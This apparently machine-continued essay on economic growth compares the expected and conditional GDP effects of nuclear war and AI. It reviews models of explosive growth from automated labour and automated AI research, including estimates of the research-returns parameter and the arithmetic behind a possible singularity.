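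A fall in harvests also has to be converted into a fall in GDP. Farming accounts for about 4 percent of world GDP, so a 16 percent fall in harvests would reduce GDP by only about 0.6 percent if every other industry carried on as usual. But starvation would disrupt those industries too, and a calculation based on farming's share of GDP leaves that out.

### One war, two very different numbers

Suppose nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would destroy 50 percent of world GDP. The expected effect is 1 percent of 50 percent, which lowers annual growth by 0.5 percentage points. The conditional effect, if war happens, is to halve GDP within about a year. No published projection of an AI boom changes output that fast. Even at 30 percent growth a year, output takes 2.6 years to double.

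The 1 percent was only an illustration, and it is about the 75th percentile of the specialists' answers in the 2024 survey. The next table uses the survey results instead. The 20 percent loss is the gap that remained after nine years in Dresch and Baum's calculation, and the 50 percent loss is about what Japan suffered in 1945. Both are losses for a single country, which the table applies to the whole world.

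| Forecast | Chance per year | Expected effect, 20% loss | Expected effect, 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 2024 | 0.05% | −0.01 points | −0.02 points |
| Specialists' median, 2024 | 0.24% | −0.05 points | −0.12 points |
| Specialists' upper quartile, 2024 | 0.97% | −0.19 points | −0.49 points |

At the specialists' median estimate, the expected effect of nuclear war is about the same as the low estimates for climate damage, although a war that did happen would halve the economy.

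The assumed economic loss has to match the event being forecast. Ten million deaths is about 0.1 percent of humanity, and a war of that size might leave most of the world economy intact. A 50 percent loss better fits the 2022 question about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which gives an expected effect of about 0.05 percentage points a year for the experts and 0.03 for the superforecasters. Multiplying the 2.2 percent from 2005 by a 50 percent loss would be the worst mismatch. The result, 1.1 points a year, is comparable to the high estimate for climate change, but only because it assumes a single bomb would halve the world economy.

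All these figures also assume that the lost output never comes back. If GDP instead returns steadily to its old path over 20 years, then with the illustrative 1 percent chance and 50 percent loss, expected GDP settles about 5 percent below that path. Averaged over 30 years, that is 0.17 percentage points a year instead of 0.5. The optimistic recovery studies therefore imply a much smaller expected effect, although the conditional effect in the year of the war stays the same.

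Comparing AI's conditional effect with nuclear war's expected effect greatly distorts the ranking. Growth in Anthropic's "extreme" scenario is 15.4 percent a year, which is 13.4 points above the 2 percent baseline. Setting that gain against nuclear war's expected effect of minus 0.12 points makes AI look more than a hundred times as powerful, but comparing two conditional effects or two expected effects gives a very different result.

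| | AI boom | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| If it happens | +13.4 points a year | −50% within a year or so |
| Multiplied by its probability | +1.3 points a year | −0.12 points a year |

The bottom row gives the boom an illustrative 10 percent chance and uses the specialists' median for war, which makes AI's expected effect about eleven times as large as war's. If the boom's chance were one in a thousand, its expected effect would be 0.013 points and war's would be nine times as large. The two effects are equal when the boom's chance is about 0.9 percent. People who put it well above that can reasonably say that AI matters more for expected growth. They still can't say that an AI boom would change the economy faster than a nuclear war, because the war's effect in the top row is much larger.

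### AI catastrophe as a GDP outcome

The comparison so far has covered only an AI boom. Because nuclear war is a disaster by definition, a fair comparison should also include AI's worst outcomes. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that a commission of the medical journal The Lancet singled out the malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine as two threats that carry some risk of human extinction this century.

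The commission took its probabilities from the 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about nuclear and other catastrophic risks. The forecasts about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity came from the same tournament. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and the AI specialists put it at 3 percent, which is about 0.005 and 0.04 percent a year. Extinction would permanently destroy all of GDP, so these risks lower expected GDP by about 0.005 and 0.04 percentage points a year.

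For the superforecasters, human extinction caused by AI therefore has about a fifth of the expected effect of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity and halves output. For the specialists, the two are nearly equal. But the superforecasters judged both risks, while the specialists each judged the risk in their own field, and people who think a danger is large may be more likely to specialise in it.

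These forecasts are also four years old, and some people close to the technology now give far higher ones. Anderson quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. That is over 1 percent a year, so the expected loss is more than 1 point a year, nearly nine times the figure for nuclear war at the specialists' median. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but the ranking depends heavily on whose probability is used.

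The best-known picture of AI's two extremes is a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional branch of the US central bank. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr plot US GDP per person since 1870 and extend it to 2050 along four lines. The first continues the historical growth of 1.9 percent a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would leave people a few thousand dollars a year richer in 2050 than on the first. Wynne and Derr consider this second line more reasonable than the extremes. The third, a "benign" singularity, rises steeply as machines learn to produce everything. The fourth drops to zero because humanity dies out.

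In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey objects that the two extreme lines in Wynne and Derr's chart aren't based on any model or data. That is true, and Wynne and Derr call the lines hypothetical and see little evidence for giving either much weight. A similar chart in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* has a firmer basis, because its lines for world GDP per person follow five published studies. But both charts show only what would happen if a scenario occurred, so a reader has to supply the probability of each scenario to compare it with nuclear war.

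Even an unlikely extinction can matter to expected GDP. An extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth for ten years makes GDP about 3 percent larger in 2050. At the yearly risk the AI specialists estimated in 2022, the chance of extinction between 2025 and 2050 is about 1 percent, which lowers expected GDP in 2050 by about 1 percent and cancels a third of that gain. A 10 percent chance would lower expected GDP by about three times the gain.

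The boom line can't go into such an average as drawn, because it rises without limit. Even a one in a million chance of infinite GDP makes the expected value infinite, so AI would have the largest expected effect in every comparison. The practical fix is to cap growth in the boom at a stated rate, such as 15.4 or 30 percent a year, and give that rate a probability.

The chart's extinction line falls to zero, which makes sense only for total GDP, because with no people left, GDP per person is zero divided by zero. Measured by total GDP, extinction is a 100 percent loss, only twice as large as a halving, so deaths need a separate count here too.

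The risks from AI and nuclear war also overlap. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could help cause one by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. Suppose AI raised the annual risk of nuclear war by half from the specialists' estimate of 0.24 percent. If a war caused a 50 percent loss, the extra risk would lower expected growth by 0.06 points a year. That reduction should be counted as an effect of AI, and not again under nuclear war.

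### Why a rebound is not new growth

Economies can grow very fast after a collapse. If an attack cut output to 50 percent of its old level and recovery brought it back to 80 percent in nine years, as in Dresch and Baum's calculation, growth would average 5.4 percent a year, the same rate as in Anthropic's "substantial" AI scenario. If output had fallen to 30 percent, the same recovery would require 11.5 percent a year. Growth is faster after the worse collapse, even though in both cases the economy is still a fifth smaller than before the war.

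Japan shows the same effect in real data. By Maddison's estimates, its GDP grew about 9 percent a year in the eight years after 1945, roughly doubling, but that only brought it back to its wartime peak. Rebuilding can be fast because people need to replace machines and reconnect suppliers but already know how to make what they lost. An AI boom in a rich country would have to raise output above any level the country had reached before.

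One remedy is to count growth only from the previous peak, as Moll's bet on US growth does. A stricter test is to compare GDP with the path it would have followed without the war. If GDP would have grown 2 percent a year, it would have been about 20 percent above its pre-war level after nine years. An economy that had recovered to 80 percent of its pre-war level by then would be a third below that path, and it would still be well below the path when it passed its old peak.

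## Growth when machines can replace workers

The main argument that AI could make even rich economies grow explosively is that it could replace workers. People can save and build more machines, but they can't build more workers, so a shortage of workers eventually limits growth. AI and robots that could do everything workers do would remove that limit, because factories could in effect produce the workforce. People who make this argument also point out that for thousands of years, more output meant more food and therefore more people, and growth sped up.

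### The long acceleration

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, which everyone can then use, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The second is that when technology improves, the population grows until incomes fall back to their old level. Together, these assumptions imply that when the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

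The figures roughly fit. By Kremer's estimates, world population grew less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC. Growth averaged 0.037 percent a year over the next 10,000 years and 0.073 percent over the 1,600 years after that, and it reached 2 percent in the 1960s.

Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with each other when the last ice age ended and rising seas covered the land between them. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions rank in the same order by land area, and so presumably by population when they separated. The two rankings had a 1 in 24 chance of matching by luck. But the sample is only four regions, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may simply have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming.

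Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies the idea to the GDP of the whole world, using estimates that go back to 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his equation is

growth rate = c × Y^B

where Y is world output and c is a constant. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent.

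*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses an example to show why growth accelerates. An economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of all other inputs, such as workers and machines. If both double, output quadruples, because there are twice as many workers and each produces twice as much. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each instead of one. Both go from two units to six, and output rises ninefold.

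If growth kept rising like this, output would become infinite on a definite date, which growth economists call a singularity. Roodman's median date is 2047. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did a similar calculation for world population and got 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has been slowing since 1968. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He concludes that growth is less stable than it looks and could speed up or collapse. When his model includes natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated boom ends in a crash.

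Robin Hanson's model from 2000, which Roodman describes, treats history as a series of steady growth rates rather than a smooth curve. The rates arrived with toolmaking, farming and industry, and each was much higher than the one before. Hanson suggested that in the next stage the economy would double in a matter of days, but he was extrapolating from very few transitions.

### Steady growth since 1900

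An accelerating curve fits the modern record badly. According to Davidson, the world economy grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020. Roodman's estimate of B implies that the growth rate should have risen about 2.5-fold over that period, but growth was slower than before 1970. The fitted model's median prediction for 2020 is 7 percent growth, about twice the actual average over the previous two decades. The mismatch goes back further in the richest countries. When Roodman fitted his model to French GDP per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the median prediction.

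The curve can also predict too little growth. Someone who had fitted it to the data up to 1700 would have given only a 5 percent chance to a world economy as large as that of 1820. This suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past rather than part of a smooth acceleration. The growth rate may have risen once, between about 1500 and 1900, and then stopped rising. The estimates for earlier centuries are too rough to rule that out.

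When Davidson anchored the forecast to recent growth, the median date for the first year of 30 percent growth moved from 2043 to 2082, and the 80 percent range became 2035 to 2870. That range is so wide that the historical data do little to narrow forecasts for this century.

The best explanation for the break is that, from about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that the most plausible models then predict steady growth. In these semi-endogenous growth models, research produces growth but new ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers must keep rising just to keep growth steady. The same models predict accelerating growth if more output again leads to more labour. The long acceleration is therefore evidence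 about AI only if machines can replace workers.

### When machinery does all the work

In today's economy, each extra machine raises output by less than the one before. Davidson imagines handing out laptops to workers, who get more done at first, until eventually nobody is left to use another one. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, which includes machinery, buildings and anything else built for use in production. In a standard model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent.

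How much a shortage of workers limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between machinery and labour, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. If the elasticity is below one, workers are essential, and no amount of machinery can fully make up for a shortage of them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put it at one or less today. If machines could do every job, they would be perfect substitutes for workers, and doubling the machinery, including the computers and robots that act as workers, would double output.

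Growth would depend on three numbers. Let K be the value of all machinery and A the output that each unit of it produces in a year, so that total output is AK. People invest a share s of output, which adds sAK of new machinery. A share d of the old machinery wears out, which removes dK. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate of machinery, and output grows at the same rate as long as A stays the same:

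growth = sA − d

If an economy saves 25 percent of its output, 5 percent of its machinery wears out each year, and each unit of machinery produces a third of a unit of output a year, the economy grows about 3 percent a year. To grow 30 percent a year at the same saving and depreciation rates, each unit of machinery would have to produce 1.4 units of output a year.

A is roughly one third in today's economy, and the formula also describes how fast the stock of machinery grows today. If people invested more today, machinery would outgrow the workforce, A would fall, and growth would slow down again. If machines did all the work, A would hold steady and the extra growth from investing more would last. But full automation alone would not make growth explosive. If the average machine still took three years to produce its own value, the economy would grow only about 3 percent a year.

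Trammell and Korinek are more optimistic. They find that automating production alone would sharply raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still did all the research. This is partly because technology would keep improving the machines, raising A and with it the growth rate. How quickly growth rises depends heavily on the pace of improvement. If A starts at one third and rises 2 percent a year, growth starts at about 5 percent and takes roughly 70 years to reach 30 percent.

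They also consider an economy in which robots can build robots but people are still needed to make consumer goods. If machinery contributes a third of the value of those goods and grows 30 percent a year, consumption grows only 10 percent a year. Robot production could therefore grow much faster than living standards.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that starts out only partly automated, where accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks. More data or more machinery alone produces only finite growth, but together they can produce a singularity, even if machines and workers are poor substitutes at first.

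### What a digital worker would have to cost

Whether A could reach 1.4 depends largely on the price of machines that replace people. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate this price at about 15,000 dollars per digital worker, based on the price of AI chips and electricity and a best guess that the human brain does 10^15 calculations a second. They conclude that growth would exceed 30 percent if people saved at least 20 percent of output, a normal rate in Western countries.

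Combining their equation with the growth formula shows what other prices would mean for growth. The table assumes 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation. The last column gives the cost of the digital worker alone, but the equation also accounts for the ordinary machinery and buildings the worker would use.

| Output per unit of machinery | Time to produce its own value | Growth per year | Cost of a digital worker |
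|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 years | 3% | 130,000 dollars |
| 0.6 | 20 months | 10% | 56,000 dollars |
| 0.8 | 15 months | 15% | 37,000 dollars |
| 1.4 | 9 months | 30% | 17,000 dollars |

An eightfold increase in the cost of a digital worker would reduce explosive growth to ordinary growth, and the cost is uncertain by more than a factor of eight. Erdil and Besiroglu say that matching the brain might take ten times as much computing as their best guess. A digital worker would then cost 150,000 dollars, and growth would be 2.5 percent.

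The 15,000 dollar figure also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial systems that cost about 100,000 dollars each. If every digital worker needed one, growth would be about 4 percent. Chips wear out or become outdated quickly. If they depreciated by 30 percent a year instead of 5, people would have to save about 40 percent of output to reach 30 percent growth. Some East Asian countries have saved that much.

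The estimate is too cautious in other respects. It includes the cost of computing for each digital worker around the clock, while a person works only about a quarter of the hours in a year. Many jobs need no robot body, and one robot could cover several shifts. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the price of computing to keep halving every 2.5 years or so, which would cut it to a tenth in a little over eight years. In Hanson's 2001 model of machine labour, which they summarise, growth rises from 4.3 percent to about 40 percent a year, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving. Cheap computing makes a high A believable for office work, but much less so for building and nursing, which depend on the price of robots.

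### How fast people could build the machines

The growth formula assumes that saved money becomes working machines at once, but factories take time to build. If growth would be 30 percent without delays, a one-year delay before new investment starts producing lowers it to 23 percent, and a three-year delay lowers it to 17 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the effect of a few years' delay as minor. That is fair if the question is whether growth would be far above 3 percent, but such delays could easily keep it from reaching 30 percent.

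*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests growth could be faster. It considers a robot that earns twice its price in a year and so pays for itself within six months. If the owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double within months, and outside investors could speed this up. With the 25 percent saving rate used above, machinery that productive would give growth of 45 percent a year.

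But the first robots would go to the jobs where they earn the most, and returns would fall as robots spread to less valuable work. The A in the formula is also an average over all capital, including houses, roads and power lines. A robot that pays for itself in six months is good evidence that robot production would boom, but weaker evidence that the whole economy would.

### Davidson's estimate and Benjamin Jones's review

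In 2021, Davidson assessed whether the world economy could grow more than 30 percent a year by 2100. He compared the long acceleration in growth with the steady growth since 1900, looked for models that could explain both, and considered objections. When he assumed that machines could replace workers, many models produced explosive growth, including some that economists had built to explain the steady growth of the 20th century.

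Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Multiplying the two gives more than 10 percent. His appendix gives an overall estimate of about 30 percent, but Erdil and Besiroglu report that figure as the chance of explosive growth if advanced AI arrives. The difference between the overall chance and the chance given advanced AI matters more now that AI has progressed so far. Someone who considers such AI 90 percent likely by 2100 and accepts Davidson's one in three would put the overall chance at 30 percent.

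The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who compiled the US growth accounts) reviewed the report and considered 30 percent growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise is conceivable. Benjamin Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting point. Measured from 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, which would make 300 percent growth conceivable by the same logic. History clearly shows only a rise of about 3 percentage points. Davidson answered that the same reasoning would have led an economist in 1600 to rule out 3 percent growth. That is a good reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth, but it doesn't make it likely.

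Benjamin Jones also pointed out that 25 years of 30 percent growth in income per person would make people about 700 times richer. Americans today have only about 100 times the income needed for bare survival. Davidson replied that ten years at 30 percent would be comparable to a century at 3 percent, which is extreme but easier to imagine. Benjamin Jones agreed that a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible. Much of the dispute was therefore about how long such growth could last, so forecasters who predict 30 percent growth should always say for how many years.

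Their hardest disagreement was over whether more machines would give people more of what they want. Self-driving cars can replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. In the growth formula, A would fall as machines accumulated, even if every job were automated. Faster travel would require new inventions, so the answer partly depends on whether AI can also do research.

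Davidson replied that output could rise very far before people ran out of useful things to buy. The world produces about 10,000 dollars per person a year, while some people spend more than a million. If AI let everyone spend a million a year within 18 years, output would rise a hundredfold, or about 30 percent a year. Benjamin Jones objected that poor countries are poor largely because of problems such as corruption and conflict, which AI may not solve. Another problem is that rich people spend a lot on things that can't be mass-produced, such as houses in the best locations. Davidson's example shows that people would want the extra output, but it doesn't show that machines could supply it.

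### Regulation

Airline owners and pilots have good reasons to resist technology that makes their planes and skills worthless, and Benjamin Jones expected such groups to slow AI down. Erdil and Besiroglu examine regulation as one of nine objections to explosive growth. Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, ban AI from certain work in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from developers.

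Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The possible gains are enormous, so each country would be tempted to allow what others forbid. AI systems also become cheaper to train over time, which makes restrictions harder to enforce. As a precedent, they cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s.

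The English example shows that people get around bans, but it took them decades. Regulation can keep growth below 30 percent by slowing AI down, without stopping it. If AI eventually makes the economy a hundred times as large, spreading that gain over 20 years gives average growth of 26 percent a year, and over 40 years, 12 percent.

Davidson argues that one permissive country would be enough, since others would copy it or fall behind. That is plausible in the long run, but world growth would rise slowly. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output grew 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew 3 percent. World growth would be 5.7 percent in the first year and would take about 12 years to reach 20 percent.

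### Land and energy

Even an economy run by machines needs land, energy and raw materials. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input, which they call land, to their model. Growth no longer speeds up forever but settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth = growth of technology ÷ land's share of income

Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If their share is 5 percent and machines can replace workers, the economy grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. Without automation, labour is also in fixed supply, and the economy grows only about 1.5 times as fast as technology improves. If technology improves 1.3 percent a year, as it has in the United States since the 1950s, automation would raise long-run growth from about 2 percent to 26 percent a year.

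However, the long run could be very far away. With the saving and depreciation rates used earlier, if machinery initially produces a third of its value a year, growth in this model starts at about 4.5 percent and is still below 10 percent after 50 years. If machinery initially produces 1.4 times its value a year, growth starts near 30 percent. The disagreement over A therefore matters more in the coming decades than the scarcity of land.

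Erdil and Besiroglu ask how much room the economy has left to grow. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold. At 30 percent growth a year, and without using land more efficiently, the economy would fill that space in 16 years, but only by building over every farm and forest. Energy use could grow for longer. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, so energy use growing 30 percent a year would take more than 32 years to match that rate.

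Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They calculate that if AI raised growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year, the world would reach the Earth's energy limits within decades instead of millennia. So physical limits rule out a century of explosive growth on Earth, but they allow a decade or two of it, which is the period that matters in a comparison with climate change or ageing.

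A more immediate problem is how quickly people can build mines and power stations. At 30 percent growth, the energy supply would have to double every 2.6 years unless efficiency improved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that capturing 3.6 billion megawatts of solar power would take 20 billion tons of copper, or roughly 900 years of mining at today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent, so 30 percent would be only twice as fast as China's peak. But China was catching up with richer countries and could buy equipment from them, while a world growing 30 percent a year would have no outside supplier.

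They judge that shortages of land, energy and capital are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. That seems reasonable for land and total energy supply, but less convincing for construction, where a few years of delay could bring growth down to the teens.

### Goods that people want from other people

People might still pay for human teachers, therapists or athletes even when machines could do the job better. Chess players still earn money from tournaments, although computers have long been stronger. If customers insist on people for some services, those services could hold back the whole economy, just like tasks that machines cannot do.

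Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much GDP could grow in that case. They assume that machines can produce almost unlimited amounts of everything else and that all workers move into the human-only services. The result depends on the share of tasks that only people can do and on how easily consumers accept other goods in place of human services (again, an elasticity of substitution).

| Share of tasks only people can do | GDP gain, elasticity 0.71 | GDP gain, elasticity 0.33 |
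|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 128 times | 8 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider 5 to 10 percent and an elasticity of about 0.7 realistic, so they think this preference is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Even the smallest gain in the table, which is eightfold, would be enough for about eight years of 30 percent growth if it came quickly. Spread over 30 years, it would amount to only 7 percent a year.

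The table also depends heavily on workers changing jobs. In the bottom right case, three quarters of all work would disappear, and the people who did it would have to become as good at teaching or therapy as the people already doing those jobs. If none of them changed jobs, GDP would only double. Doubling over 15 years means growth of 4.7 percent a year, close to what Moll and Imas expect.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that military strength or chip production could still grow explosively if GDP did not. That would be important, but in saying so they concede the point about GDP. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 percent if AI can do nearly all work, and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their case against ruling out explosive growth is strong. The 50 percent estimate is harder to defend, because it requires digital workers and robots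 to be cheap and to spread within a decade or two, and growth models take both conditions as inputs rather than predicting them.

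## Growth when AI does the research

If AI did research in addition to other work, better technology would provide more AI researchers, which would improve the technology further. This could accelerate growth, but only if the extra researchers more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Why research needs ever more researchers

Semi-endogenous growth models describe this race with two quantities, the number of researchers N and the level of technology T:

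growth rate of technology = c × N^λ ÷ T^β

Here c is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. λ is usually below one because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by 74 percent. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, each doubling of technology cuts growth by about a third if the number of researchers stays the same.

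Ideas get harder to find because nobody can discover the same thing twice, and people tend to discover the easy things first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains in AI that have already been used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and balancing the size of a model against the amount of data. The same has happened in computer hardware, farming and drug development, where maintaining steady progress has taken far more research labour over time.

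With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, the number of researchers must rise by 0.75 percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology to keep growth from slowing. The number of human researchers can't keep rising forever, because the share of people who do research can't exceed 100 percent and populations are starting to shrink.

### When better technology means more researchers

The number of AI researchers depends on technology itself. If better software lets each one run on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what this does to the formula. N now rises in step with T, so

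growth rate of technology = c × T^(λ − β)

with a new constant c. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to added research effort exceed the rate at which ideas get harder. The equation has the same form as the one Roodman fitted to the history of world output. With the numbers above, the power is 0.2, and each doubling of technology raises its growth rate by about 15 percent.

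Suppose technology starts at a level of 1 and grows 50 percent a year. (This is the rate at each instant, which compounds to 65 percent over a full year.) If the power is above zero, the model reaches a singularity after

years = 1 ÷ (starting growth rate × power)

That is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2), or ten years. The table compares this case with two others that start at the same speed.

| Year | Level of technology, power 0.2 | Power 0 | Power −0.2 |
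|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 10 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

Growth stays at 50 percent a year if the power is zero, and fades to 25 percent by year ten if it is minus 0.2. After two years the three paths are still so close that ordinary measurement error would make them hard to tell apart. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to the power. It takes 20 years to arrive at a power of 0.1, and 200 years at 0.01.

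In this model, automating research therefore sets off an intelligence explosion only if λ is larger than β. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain, writing in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ ÷ β, which they call r. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. When progress is steady, r equals the number of times technology doubles each time research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past data. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software multiplies by about 2.5 each year and the staff of leading AI companies by about 2.4. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.33 times a year and staff 1.24 times, so r is 1.07. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates.

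| Field of research | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI software, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All but one of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Most of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's own figure comes from the pace of efficiency gains, which estimates put at 9 to 117 percent a year (as instantaneous rates). The lowest would give an r of 0.1 and the highest 1.4. The low estimate counts only improvements that help at any scale, and leaves out those that help only on ever larger computers. That distinction hardly matters while companies keep buying chips, but it matters a great deal if software is supposed to accelerate without more chips.

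In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The same speed-up takes nine years in the worked example. The starting growth rate multiplied by the power would have to be six times as large for it to happen in a year and a half.

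According to Tadepalli, a high r for efficiency isn't sufficient either. Efficiency supplies more AI researchers, but only for tasks AI can do. If AI takes over the remaining tasks too slowly, the people still doing them slow the research. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this takeover from the length of task that AI models can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling automates roughly 60 percent of the research work people still do.

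Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against quoting this as a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines instead whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and finds that this would happen if each extra point made AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, the company's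 engineers went from no clear benefit to a reported fourfold gain in productivity. That is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the next one. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the threshold is still ahead but getting closer. They report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

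### Several kinds of research at once

Better chips also let companies run more AI researchers, and AI can help design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research fields with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress and automation in one field make research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. "Explosive" here means that the growth rate keeps rising, not that it has passed 30 percent.

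The exact condition uses a table with a row and a column for each field and for each stock bought with output, such as chips. Each entry is the percentage by which the row's pace of improvement rises when the column's level rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies a change, is greater than 1. With a single field, the only entry is 1 + λ − β, so the test is the same as before.

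Two fields are enough to show how the network matters. Let a and d be the effects of software and chip technology on their own pace of improvement, both below 1, and let b and c be their effects on each other. The condition is then

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Suppose a and d are both 0.7, so that progress in either field alone would fade. If b and c are 0.4, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.09, and the two fields accelerate together. If b and c are 0.2, the left side is 0.04 and progress fades. If only one field helps the other, the left side is zero, however strong that help is.

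In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Even a small amount of automation elsewhere can therefore matter if software is already near the threshold. In the two-field example, if a is 0.95 and d is 0.8, b and c only need to be slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. If a is 0.7 and d is unchanged, they need to be about 0.25.

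The six-year figure depends most on the simulation's assumption that AI does all software research. It also depends on how fast AI is improving at the start, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and how much the fields help each other. In the one-field formula, a singularity after six years requires the starting growth rate times the power to be 0.17. Halving either number doubles the wait to 12 years. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation advances fast enough, so the speed of automation is another input to estimate.

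*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, an earlier note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), gives rough odds that progress would accelerate: 50 percent with better software alone, 75 percent with better chip designs as well, and 90 percent if robots also built the chip factories. These odds assume that AI has already automated the work and that regulation or other human obstacles don't get in the way. They are odds that progress would speed up, not estimates of how fast it would be. New software can be used almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build, so the loop most likely to accelerate would also take the longest to start.

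The economic loop could start before GDP changes much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in such a model can be the revenue of a single AI company, which buys more chips as it grows. By their figures, the software loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, so extra chips and data would have to supply the other 0.4.

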